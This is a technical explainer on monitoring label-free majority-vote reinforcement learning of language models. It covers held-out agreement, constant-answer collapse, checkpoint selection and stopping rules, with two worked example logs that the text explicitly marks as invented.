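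During the first pass through a large dataset, every training question is new to the model when it generates its rollouts, so the training vote share already measures agreement on unseen questions. In the 7B run on DAPO by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked during this pass. A held-out set would mainly have reduced noise there, because it contains the same questions at every measurement. Once training questions repeat, a held-out set also measures agreement on unseen questions, which the training log no longer does.

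Constant-answer collapse should show up on unseen questions at least as early as on training questions. In Ding's model, the log-odds of an answer are u_i + λv, where each question has its own u_i and all questions share v. As training sharpens a question, its u_i moves further toward the answer it already favors, so v has to grow more to overturn that answer. An unseen question keeps its original u_i and therefore flips sooner. This is a prediction from the equations. Real networks also transfer some sharpening to unseen questions, which would narrow the difference.

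Improvements also extend to unseen questions. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the same model would produce. Only about three of the 68 initially correct majority answers became wrong.

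### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside about 200 questions from the same source as the training questions and remove near-duplicates. Wilson and colleagues compared their 134 test problems with 29,000 training problems and found one exact copy and two close matches.
2. Freeze the question set, the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length cap and the answer-extraction program. A change in any of them can shift agreement without any change in the model.
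3. Sample the starting model 64 times per question and store the majority answers. Then sample it another 16 times per question to see how often the majority answer differs by chance.
4. Every 50 steps or so, sample 16 responses per question and save the checkpoint.
5. Log the mean vote share, the answer concentration, the fraction of questions whose majority answer matches the stored one, and the fraction of responses with no readable answer.

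The share of readable answers matters because the vote can look normal while the output degrades. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, this share fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, while the accuracy of the majority answers stayed flat and the votes became steadily more concentrated.

The held-out questions should be about as difficult as the training questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. On a much harder set, rising agreement would mostly mean that the model is settling on wrong answers. Logging agreement separately for questions with high and low starting vote shares makes a difference in difficulty between the two sets easier to see.

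Comparing the majority answers with the stored ones also limits how much accuracy can have changed. If a fraction d of the majority answers differ from the stored ones, the accuracy of the majority answers on these questions has changed by at most d. A single attempt is less accurate than the majority answer by at most 1 − v, where v is the mean vote share. Therefore

single-attempt accuracy ≥ A₀ − d − (1 − v)

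where A₀ is the accuracy of the stored answers. Its value is unknown without labels, but it doesn't change during training. With a vote share of 0.90 and 5% of the answers changed, a single attempt is at most 15 points less accurate than the starting model's vote. If that vote was reasonably accurate, accuracy cannot fall to near zero while agreement is high and most stored answers survive.

A large d is not necessarily bad. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, at least 16 of the 134 majority answers (12%) changed, and 13 of those changes were corrections. Distinguishing corrections from new errors requires labels.

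### Cost and precision

One measurement with 200 questions and 16 samples each requires 3,200 responses. A training step with 64 questions and eight rollouts each requires 512, so a measurement requires as much sampling as 6.25 training steps. Measuring every 50 steps adds 12.5% to the sampling, and measuring every 100 steps adds about 6%. Total compute increases by a smaller percentage because the extra responses need no parameter updates. The initial 80 samples per question require as much sampling as about 31 training steps, but they are drawn only once.

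The precision of these measurements can be estimated for pairwise agreement, the fraction of response pairs with the same answer. Suppose its true value varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30. On a question with one answer at 60% and four others at 10% each, 16 samples add sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.13. The standard error of the mean over 200 questions is then

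√(0.30² + 0.13²) / √200 = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. It cannot exceed about 3.5 points, because values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5.

Comparisons between checkpoints are more precise because they use the same questions. If agreement shifts by a similar amount on every question, only sampling noise remains, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.13/√200, or 1.3 points. It would be 3.3 points if each checkpoint were tested on new questions. A 4-point rise would therefore be clear on the frozen set but could easily be noise if the questions had changed.

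Answer concentration is the proportion of the 200 questions that share the same majority answer. If six questions share one, concentration is 3%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A rise to 20 questions, or 10%, would be much larger than sampling error would explain.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Before training, answers that many samples share are more often correct. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore treats agreement as an unsupervised proxy for accuracy. How good the proxy is depends on a relation between two quantities. If a model gives answer k with probability p_k, two independent attempts agree with probability

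agreement = Σ p_k²

whereas a single attempt is correct with probability p_y, where y is the true answer. Agreement includes every answer, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the correct one.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the sum of squares the "predicted accuracy", meaning the accuracy the model would have if the true answers followed its own probabilities. In the paper's example, the true answer is A 70% of the time, but the model answers A only 20% of the time and B otherwise. The predicted accuracy is 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, and the real accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%.

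Without further assumptions, agreement only sets an upper limit on accuracy. Since p_y² is one term of the sum, p_y cannot exceed the square root of the agreement. The same limit holds for averages over many questions, so if mean agreement is 25%, accuracy is at most 50%. If mean agreement is 100%, accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Average accuracy equals average agreement if the model is calibrated, meaning that for every q, a fraction q of the pairs of a question and a possible answer to which the model gives probability q are correct. Suppose there are n such pairs for a given q. The qn correct pairs each add q to the total accuracy, so together they add q²n. All n pairs count toward the total agreement, and each adds q², so they also add q²n. Since this holds for every q, the two averages are equal.

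### The disagreement theorem

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found this equality in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared their predictions on unlabeled test images. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, networks that differed only in their random initial parameters had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks were also trained on separate data, their average error was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of the images.

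Their theorem concerns all the networks a training procedure could produce with different random choices. If the fraction of these networks predicting a class is a calibrated probability, then the expected disagreement between two networks equals the expected test error. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, summed over all classes. This limit can be loose. For the networks that differed only in their initial parameters, it was 9.8 points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

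Jiang and colleagues say the theorem also covers two random predictions from a single calibrated model. Two rollouts from one language model are predictions of this kind, so their agreement rate on held-out questions would estimate single-attempt accuracy if the model's answer probabilities were calibrated.

Checking calibration requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular because anyone with the labels could measure test error directly. In their tests of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on images from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can be useful for comparing groups of examples even when it estimates the error poorly. However, the training of these networks did not reward agreement.

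### How sharpening breaks the condition

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration even when the rewards are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is inherent in training that rewards whole responses for being right. Label-free training damages calibration more directly. The agreement reward that Hwang and Hwang analyze has an expected value of Σ p_k², the same quantity that the theorem uses to estimate accuracy.

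Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of 100 questions and gives the first a probability of 0.6. The first answer is correct on 60 questions and the second on the other 40, so the model is calibrated. The table shows the effect of the exact sharpening update from the first section with β = 1.

| Updates | Probability of the top answer | Single-attempt accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Overestimate (points) |
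|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 56.1% | 68.4% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 58.3% | 84.8% | 26.5 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 59.4% | 93.8% | 34.4 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 60.0% | 100.0% | 40.0 |

Agreement equals accuracy at the start and ends 40 points above it. Both rise here, so agreement still moves in the right direction, but only because the top answer is correct more than half the time. If the top answer were correct on only 40 of the 100 questions, sharpening would reduce accuracy from 48% to 40% while agreement rose exactly as it does here.

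Held-out questions do not prevent this, because sharpening transfers to them. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect on all 500 MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, single-attempt accuracy had risen by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples had risen by only 2.6. Most of the single-attempt gain on unseen questions therefore came from closing the gap with majority-vote accuracy. Held-out agreement can track this process, but it does not estimate accuracy.

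### Choosing a checkpoint by agreement among checkpoints

Agreement can also be measured between checkpoints from the same run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written solutions. Each checkpoint answers each held-out prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token. For each prompt, the most common answer across checkpoints becomes the reference. They then select the checkpoint whose answers match the references most often.

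The main comparison used 60 mathematics runs in 19 configurations, with 305 to 313 validation examples per run. The selected checkpoints then answered separate test questions. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Rule | Needs labels | Gain over lowest validation loss | Gain over last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | Yes | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
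| Agreement among checkpoints | No | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0 | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

Selecting checkpoints by agreement, which needs no labels, did about as well as selecting by labeled accuracy, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. The pattern was the same in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, where agreement beat validation loss by 1.08 points but its 0.12-point gain over the last checkpoint was uncertain. In the mathematics runs, using the full set of prompts instead of 32 improved selection by agreement slightly, by 0.29 points.

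Checkpoint selection could have improved accuracy only slightly in these runs. Chang and colleagues also picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so most of its apparent advantage was due to chance.

The possible gain is much larger in a label-free run that collapses, since the last checkpoint may be the worst. But the rule is also more likely to fail there, because collapsed checkpoints agree with one another. Suppose a run has 24 checkpoints and the last eight answer 1 to every question. On a hard question where the other 16 split seven, five and four among three other answers, 1 wins with eight votes. If 13 or more checkpoints had collapsed, 1 would win on every question, and the rule would give the collapsed checkpoints a perfect score.

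Excluding all checkpoints saved after answer concentration starts to rise would avoid this failure. But the remaining checkpoints might be hard to rank, because sharpening often leaves the most probable answer unchanged, as in most of the single-problem runs by He and colleagues. Two checkpoints with the same most probable answers would get the same score, even if one were much more accurate on single attempts. Chang and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so their gains are weak evidence for label-free training.

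### Uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a rule for choosing a reinforcement learning checkpoint without a validation set. To score a checkpoint, the rule ranks the questions from the last 100 training steps by the average negative log-probability per token of the model's responses, keeps the most uncertain few percent, and averages their rewards. It then selects the checkpoint with the highest score. With eight questions per step and a cutoff of 3%, each score depends on 24 questions. The rule uses only values that the trainer already logs.

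Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer on three datasets and tested each on four benchmarks. For the three datasets, the rule was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, more often than selecting by average training reward, selecting by validation reward or taking the last checkpoint. The evidence is limited because the models were small, each setting had three random seeds, and results varied widely between seeds. They also chose the cutoff by labeled accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks.

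The rule needs no validation data, but it still needs labels, because the rewards in these runs came from correct answers. With a majority-vote pseudo-reward, the score is the mean vote share on the most uncertain questions. In the MATH run by Ye and colleagues that ended in a constant answer, a score based on true rewards would presumably have fallen, while one based on vote share would have approached 100% and selected a collapsed checkpoint. Changing the cutoff would not help, because once all rollouts agree, every subset of questions gets the same score.

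Using the starting model's majority answers as fixed labels would prevent this failure, since a constant answer would match few of them. But every corrected answer would then count as an error, which would favor checkpoints that had changed little. Nguyen and colleagues did not test either variant.

### Reading the training and held-out curves together

Training and held-out agreement together can narrow down what is happening in a run, especially along with the stored majority answers. The evidence differs considerably between interpretations.

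| Training agreement | Held-out agreement | Held-out majority answers | Suggested reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Varied, mostly unchanged | Sharpening is transferring; continue | Held-out accuracy rose in the 20-step run by Wilson and colleagues |
| Near 100% | Flat, below 100% | Varied, mostly unchanged | Leveling off; more steps will add little | Small-set runs kept their held-out accuracy, but this agreement pattern is untested |
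| Rising or near 100% | Rising toward 100% | More and more questions share one answer | Constant-answer collapse; stop and return to an earlier checkpoint | The end state is well documented, but the warning time is unknown |
| Rising | Falling | Many changed or unreadable | Possible damage to unseen questions; pause and inspect | Untested |

The recommendation to continue is less certain than the recommendation to stop, because rising agreement could also mean that the model is settling on wrong answers, even when its answers vary across questions. The stored answers can only limit how much accuracy the vote could have lost. If few of them have changed, the vote is still about as accurate as it was at the start.

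Held-out agreement levels off because, under GRPO, a fully saturated training set can no longer change the model. Any remaining uncertainty on unseen questions will then probably stay. Stopping at that point saves compute, but continuing on a small training set is unlikely to do much harm.

A rise in held-out answer concentration is the strongest reason to stop, and the stored answers show how many questions have switched to the same answer. If the majority answer is 1 for 20 of the 200 questions, up from six at the start, at least 14 questions have switched to 1. Improvement could explain a few of these switches, but a model would rarely correct so many answers to the same number.

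## Combining the signals into a stopping rule

A person watching several training curves can usually find reasons both to stop and to continue. A stopping rule avoids this by specifying, before the run starts, which signals count, how large and lasting a change must be, and which saved checkpoint to keep. Applying the rule requires no labels, but choosing its settings often does. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compared 16 stopping rules for image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. It used correct labels to rank the rules and pick the best one, although none of the rules used them.

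### Whole runs or single questions

Training can stop on one question and continue on the rest. TTRL-Guard, for example, skips updates on contested questions. This suits test-time training on a small set, where the main danger is that the model locks in wrong answers to individual questions. It offers little protection against constant-answer collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it, so the output on a skipped question keeps changing as the model trains on the others. If the danger comes from shared parameters, the whole run has to stop.

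A trainer can also stop only one part of the training. *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model that could see the grading criteria. Once the imitation loss stopped falling, it removed the teacher and continued with reinforcement learning alone. The reward came from a judge model, so the training was not label-free, but the detector is a useful example of a fully specified rule.

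### Baseline and smoothing

A signal can be compared with its value at the start of the run or with its recent values. Recent values suit response length and drift, which change steadily even in healthy runs. Answer concentration should be compared with its starting value, because a slow collapse also raises the recent average. For example, if concentration grows by a tenth of its value at every checkpoint, it goes from 3% to 20% in 20 checkpoints but is never more than 21% above the average of the previous three. A comparison with the start would show a doubling after eight checkpoints.

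Smoothing reduces noise but delays the response. An average over the last k values lags a steady trend by (k − 1)/2 values. Averaging 20 values delays a signal logged at every step by about ten steps. Averaging five values delays a held-out measurement taken every 50 steps by 100 steps, so it is better to reduce that measurement's noise by sampling more questions.

Label Wave, one of the stopping rules in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracks a smoothed measure closely related to the flip rate, which is the share of training examples whose predicted class changes between epochs. It stops training at the first minimum that isn't followed by a lower value within a set waiting period. In label-free training, flips can fall to zero as the model's answers become fixed, so there may be no useful minimum.

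Zheng and colleagues compare the average loss over the last 20 steps with the average over the 20 steps before. Their detector fires when the relative decrease has stayed below 5% for five comparisons in a row, but not before step 60, and they remove the teacher at about step 200 even if the detector hasn't fired. They chose the window and the 5% tolerance on one combination of model and subject, then reused all the settings on three others. The detector fired between steps 122 and 171 in all four. This is encouraging for reusing settings between similar runs, though a leveled-off loss is easier to detect than the start of a collapse.

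### Threshold or change detection

A fixed threshold makes sense for a quantity whose values mean the same thing in different runs. Answer concentration comes closest to this, because the same answer is rarely correct for 20% of the questions in a varied set. The values of length, entropy and drift are harder to compare between runs, so it is better to look for unusual changes in them.

CUSUM, a standard statistical method for detecting change, adds up how far each new value exceeds the expected one and raises an alarm when the sum becomes too large, so it can catch small shifts that persist. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied CUSUM and two similar methods to label-free signals from self-supervised encoders, which are networks that learn to represent data without labels. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs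 of the start of a decline in only 9 of 26 cases. They also raised alarms in some runs that had no decline. These numbers don't carry over to majority voting, where different signals are available, but a better detector probably can't make up for a signal that barely reacts to the decline.

### Patience and the number of signals

Frequent checks of several signals produce many false alarms. Suppose a healthy run has 20 checks of four signals, and each signal has a 2.3% chance of crossing its threshold through noise at any check. If the noise is independent, at least one signal crosses in 84% of such runs. Requiring the same signal to cross at two consecutive checks reduces the false alarm rate to about 4%, and requiring two signals to cross at the same check reduces it to about 6%.

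The signals are not independent, because sharpening alone raises vote share and held-out agreement and lowers both kinds of entropy. Four warnings from these signals may therefore have one cause. It is more useful to combine signals that measure different things, such as answer concentration, text length or repetition, and drift from the starting model.

Patience means waiting for a warning to persist before stopping, and the model can get worse during the wait. If the trainer has saved a checkpoint from before the first warning, they can return to it and lose only compute.

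### Which checkpoint to keep

The checkpoint at the alarm is usually too late, because the model has to change before a signal reacts, and the signal then has to cross its threshold and stay there. In the 7B run by Shafayat and colleagues, the pseudo-reward and drift jumped after accuracy had begun to fall, so any alarm based on those jumps would have come after the peak. The last checkpoint before the first warning is safer. Going back a little too far usually loses little accuracy, because accuracy tends to change slowly near its peak and quickly during a collapse.

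Choosing the checkpoint at which a signal looks best is also unreliable. With majority voting, the highest vote share would often select a collapsed model. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* found the same problem with other signals. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss did no better than keeping the last one, and in every run that declined, it selected a checkpoint at or after the start of the decline.

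### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | Stops when | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step budget | The run reaches a number of updates set from a pilot run | Several similar runs | Cannot react if one run fails sooner |
| Drift budget | Divergence from the starting model passes a limit | Similar runs at different learning rates | The right limit depends on the reward, model and questions |
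| Joint-change alarm | Several signals change suddenly together | Large, varied question sets | Comes late and can miss gradual declines |
| Exhausted signal | Nearly all votes are unanimous | Small question sets | On large sets, unanimity can mean collapse |

A step budget taken from a pilot run saves compute only if several later runs use it. A pilot run at the real settings until collapse has already passed its accuracy peak, so one of its checkpoints may be as good as anything the next run will produce. It is also unclear how many steps before the pilot's collapse the budget should end. In the 7B run, accuracy peaked a third to half of the way to the constant answer, but one run is not enough to establish a general ratio.

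A drift budget adjusts to the pace of training, since a higher learning rate uses it up in fewer steps. The available measurements give only a rough idea of where to set it. A limit of 0.08 would separate the final drift that He and colleagues measured in a stable run on 32 questions from that in a collapsed run on 512. But the collapsed run may have passed its accuracy peak well before its drift reached 0.08, and nothing suggests that the same limit would work for another model.

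A joint-change alarm fits the best-documented collapses, in which agreement, drift and the text changed within a short time. It needs no pilot and adapts to each run. It detects damage that has already started, so it depends heavily on going back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Why unanimous votes give no gradient

Under GRPO, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

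If all rollouts on a question agree, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. The numerator of each rollout's advantage A_i is then zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each rollout contributes A_i × ∇ log π to the update, so the question contributes nothing. The advantage is also zero in the variant that Shafayat and colleagues used, which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts, because that mean is also 1.

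The signal drops abruptly to zero when the last dissenting rollout agrees with the rest. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the dissenting one has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38. The absolute advantages add up to 5.3, about two thirds of the 7.7 from a five-to-three vote. The quantity to log is therefore the share of questions with at least one dissenting rollout. Even if the top answer has a probability of 99% on every question, about five of 64 questions still have a dissenter among eight rollouts.

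Unanimity stops the learning only if the method subtracts the group's mean reward. In plain REINFORCE, which uses the reward itself as the advantage, every rollout in a unanimous group has an advantage of 1. Ding shows that with three rollouts and two possible answers, the average update toward the favored answer comes entirely from unanimous groups, because the contributions of the two-to-one votes cancel out. A KL penalty, an entropy bonus, or a format reward that only some rollouts earn can also keep changing the model after all votes agree.

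A practical rule is to stop when fewer than 5% of questions have a dissenting answer over a full pass through the data. If answer concentration is near its starting value, the current checkpoint is reasonable to keep, since more steps would change little. If concentration has risen, the model has probably collapsed, and an earlier checkpoint is safer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that test-time training on 30 exam problems stays stable because the gradient vanishes, while a large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model can become more consistent.

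Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure whether the training text still contains anything new. They study methods in which a model trains on questions and answers that it writes in rounds. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's text. The signal is the small model's average per-token difficulty in predicting the next round's text, minus its difficulty with the text it was fitted to. Training stops when the signal stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds.

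In six runs of 15 rounds each, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule chose the most accurate round once and stopped one to three rounds before it in the other five. The chosen checkpoints averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for the last round. The signal fell before accuracy did, so it was reasonable to keep the checkpoint from the round where the rule stopped. Setting the threshold anywhere from 5% to 20% of the signal's first value changed the average mathematics score by less than 0.4 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

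These results are promising but only partly about label-free training, since at least one of the six runs used true answers. The method also relies on new questions in each round. On a fixed question set, only the solutions can change, and the signal might be low from the start.

### Stopping while improvement is guaranteed

All the rules so far are heuristics. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule with a guarantee, for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. It represents a model's behavior as a vector η that lists how often the model takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. A reward function is also a vector, R, and the expected reward is the dot product η·R. The angle θ between the proxy and true reward vectors, after removing differences that no behavior could affect, measures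 how wrong the proxy is.

Each update moves η in some direction. Call the angle between that direction and the proxy reward φ. The true reward can lie up to θ further away, so the update is certain to increase the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The trainer can calculate cos φ from the gain in proxy reward and the distance moved. Training therefore stops at the first step for which

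(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

At first, training can move almost straight in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Later it reaches limits, such as probabilities that are already zero, and has to change direction. The proxy reward still rises, but by less for the same distance. If the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls steadily during training, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any checkpoint in the run.

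Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The true reward never fell when they used the rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee requires θ to be an upper limit on the true angle. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

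In majority-vote training, this angle turns out to be label accuracy in another form. Suppose that every question has n possible answers, the majority labels are fixed, and a fraction a of them are correct. The proxy gives 1 to the majority answer and the true reward gives 1 to the correct one. Subtracting the mean from each, because the probabilities always add up to one, gives

cos θ = a − (1 − a)/(n − 1)

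With many possible answers, cos θ is close to a. The angle is about 53° if 60% of the labels are correct and 37° if 80% are. If the labels are random, a is 1/n and the angle is exactly 90°, so the rule would stop training before the first update. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that random reward functions with many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle apart, but calls the assumption of randomness extremely dubious.

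So the angle can't be known without labels. A small labeled sample could give an estimate, but the same sample could measure accuracy directly. The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy, while the vote changes the proxy by producing new majority labels at every step. Training on stored labels from the starting model would keep it fixed.

Even if θ were known, the rule would often stop training too soon. With 100 yes/no questions, 60 of which have correct stored labels, sin θ is 0.98. As long as the labeled answers to all questions gain probability at the same rate, cos φ is 1 and training continues. When only a share s of the questions is still changing, cos φ is √s, so the rule stops training once five questions have finished. But accuracy would be certain to keep rising until 20 had finished, because until then at least 41 of the remaining questions would have correct labels and at most 40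 would have wrong ones. The rule is stricter because it also guards against reward functions that don't correspond to any possible set of correct answers.

### Reset rules in image classification

A similar problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts to a stream of unlabeled images, often by making its predictions more confident, and it can end up predicting the same class for everything. SAR, a method introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), guards against this by tracking a moving average of the prediction entropy and restoring the original model when the average falls below 0.2.

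Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method, *RDumb*, which restores the original model every 1,000 steps regardless of the signals. On long streams of gradually changing image distortions, all but one of the existing methods they tested eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. RDumb matched or beat the best of these methods. A more complicated rule is therefore worth using only if it beats a fixed budget.

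Later methods try to avoid losing everything the model has learned. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) monitors how far the model has diverged and adjusts the adaptation accordingly. *SelfAdapt* (2025), which adapts models that outline cells in microscope images, uses distance from the starting model to decide when to stop. One of its measures is the share of cells found by the original model that the adapted model misses. This is similar to counting how many stored majority answers have changed.

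Resetting makes sense for a classifier that has to keep processing an endless stream, but a language model's training run can end, and the trainer can keep an intermediate checkpoint. An entropy trigger like SAR's would also transfer poorly to language models, because label-free training lowers entropy while accuracy is still improving.

### A worked example

The numbers in this log are invented. The run trains on a large, varied set of mathematics problems and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. Concentration and pairwise agreement are measured on 200 held-out questions.

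| Step | Vote share | Answer concentration | Length (tokens) | Drift per token | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 3.0% | 910 | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 3.0% | 880 | 0.008 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.52 | 3.5% | 860 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 3.0% | 850 | 0.016 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 0.58 | 3.5% | 840 | 0.021 | 0.42 |
| 300 | 0.61 | 4.5% | 835 | 0.027 | 0.44 |
| 350 | 0.64 | 7.0% | 820 | 0.034 | 0.47 |
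| 400 | 0.72 | 13.0% | 790 | 0.049 | 0.55 |
| 450 | 0.86 | 38.0% | 560 | 0.090 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 81.0% | 310 | 0.160 | 0.93 |

The first three checkpoints serve as the baseline. After that, each of four signals can give a warning:

- Concentration is at least twice its baseline average, which here means 6.3% or more.
- Length differs by more than 25% from its average over the previous three checkpoints.
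- Drift has risen since the last checkpoint by more than twice its average rise during the baseline, here 0.008.
- Held-out agreement has risen by more than twice its average rise during the baseline, here 0.06.

Vote share gives no warning because training rewards it directly. The run stops when two or more signals give warnings at two consecutive checkpoints. The rule then keeps the latest checkpoint with no warnings.

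| Step | Warnings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | Continue |
| 250 | None | Continue |
| 300 | None | Continue |
| 350 | Concentration | Continue |
| 400 | Concentration, drift (+0.015), agreement (+0.08) | Wait for one more checkpoint |
| 450 | All four; length is 31% below its recent average | Stop and keep step 300 |

The last row of the log shows what would have happened without the rule. Measured every 50 steps from step 50 to step 500, the true accuracies were 24.1%, 27.5%, 30.2%, 32.0%, 33.1%, 33.4%, 33.8%, 31.0%, 17.5% and 4.0%. The chosen checkpoint scored 33.4%, so the stopping regret, the gap between its accuracy and that of the best checkpoint, is 0.4 points. Keeping the checkpoint at the alarm would have made the regret 16.3 points. Waiting from step 400 to step 450 used extra compute but did not affect the result.

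### A log with a false alarm

In a second invented run, many responses at first reach the length cap before giving an answer. Between steps 150 and 250, the model learns to finish in time. This table includes the true accuracies, which the rule doesn't use.

| Step | Vote share | Answer concentration | Length (tokens) | Drift per token | Held-out agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
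| 50 | 0.38 | 3.0% | 1,900 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 3.0% | 1,880 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 19.6% |
| 150 | 0.43 | 3.5% | 1,850 | 0.010 | 0.29 | 21.1% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 3.5% | 1,310 | 0.019 | 0.36 | 27.9% |
| 250 | 0.58 | 4.0% | 940 | 0.029 | 0.44 | 34.2% |
| 300 | 0.62 | 4.0% | 870 | 0.033 | 0.47 | 36.5% |
| 350 | 0.64 | 3.5% | 850 | 0.036 | 0.49 | 37.4% |
| 400 | 0.66 | 4.0% | 840 | 0.039 | 0.51 | 38.0% |
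| 450 | 0.68 | 4.5% | 835 | 0.042 | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| 500 | 0.69 | 4.0% | 830 | 0.045 | 0.54 | 38.5% |

At steps 200 and 250, length, drift and agreement all give warnings, so the same rule stops the run at step 250 and keeps the checkpoint from step 150. That checkpoint is 17.4 points less accurate than the one at step 500. Requiring warnings from two signals at two checkpoints doesn't prevent this early stop, because all three signals react to the same lasting improvement.

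Concentration barely moved in the second run, so making it a required warning would let that run continue to the end. The first run would still stop at step 450 and keep the checkpoint from step 300. But the stricter rule would miss a model that became incoherent while its answers stayed varied, or one that collapsed onto many different wrong answers. Changing the rule because of the accuracy column would also use labels. The truncation rate offers a label-free reason to continue, since fewer responses would have reached the cap as length fell and agreement rose.

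## Testing how close a stopping rule comes to the true accuracy peak

The same stopping rule lost 0.4 points of accuracy in one of the two invented logs and 17.4 in the other. Judging a rule requires many real runs, true answers that stay hidden until the rule has been applied, and simpler rules for comparison.

### Regret, lead time, misses and false alarms

Stopping regret, the accuracy lost relative to the best checkpoint, matters most to a user, but a regret figure is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The table shows the regret, in percentage points, of the rule from the previous section and of three simpler choices on the same two logs.

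| Choice | Regret, first log | Regret, second log | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signal rule | 0.4 | 17.4 | 8.9 |
| Last checkpoint | 29.8 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Fixed budget of 250 steps | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Fixed budget of 350 steps | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The stopping rule does better than keeping the last checkpoint, but training for any fixed number of steps from 200 to 450 does better than the rule. The numbers are invented, so the example isn't evidence about how real rules perform, but it shows why comparing a rule only with the last checkpoint is too easy a test.

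Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the start of the decline. The start must be defined, for example as the first checkpoint at least 2 points below the best so far, with no later recovery. In the first log, the decline started at step 400. The first warning came at step 350, a lead of 50 steps, and the alarm came at step 450, a lead of −50. A negative lead time does little harm if the rule goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

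Lead times are hard to compare without a fixed definition of when the decline starts. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the label-free signal reached zero at round 3. They date the decline from round 9 and report six rounds of warning. But accuracy at round 8 was already 4.7 points below its peak, so if the decline starts at a 2-point drop from the peak, the warning was five rounds at most.

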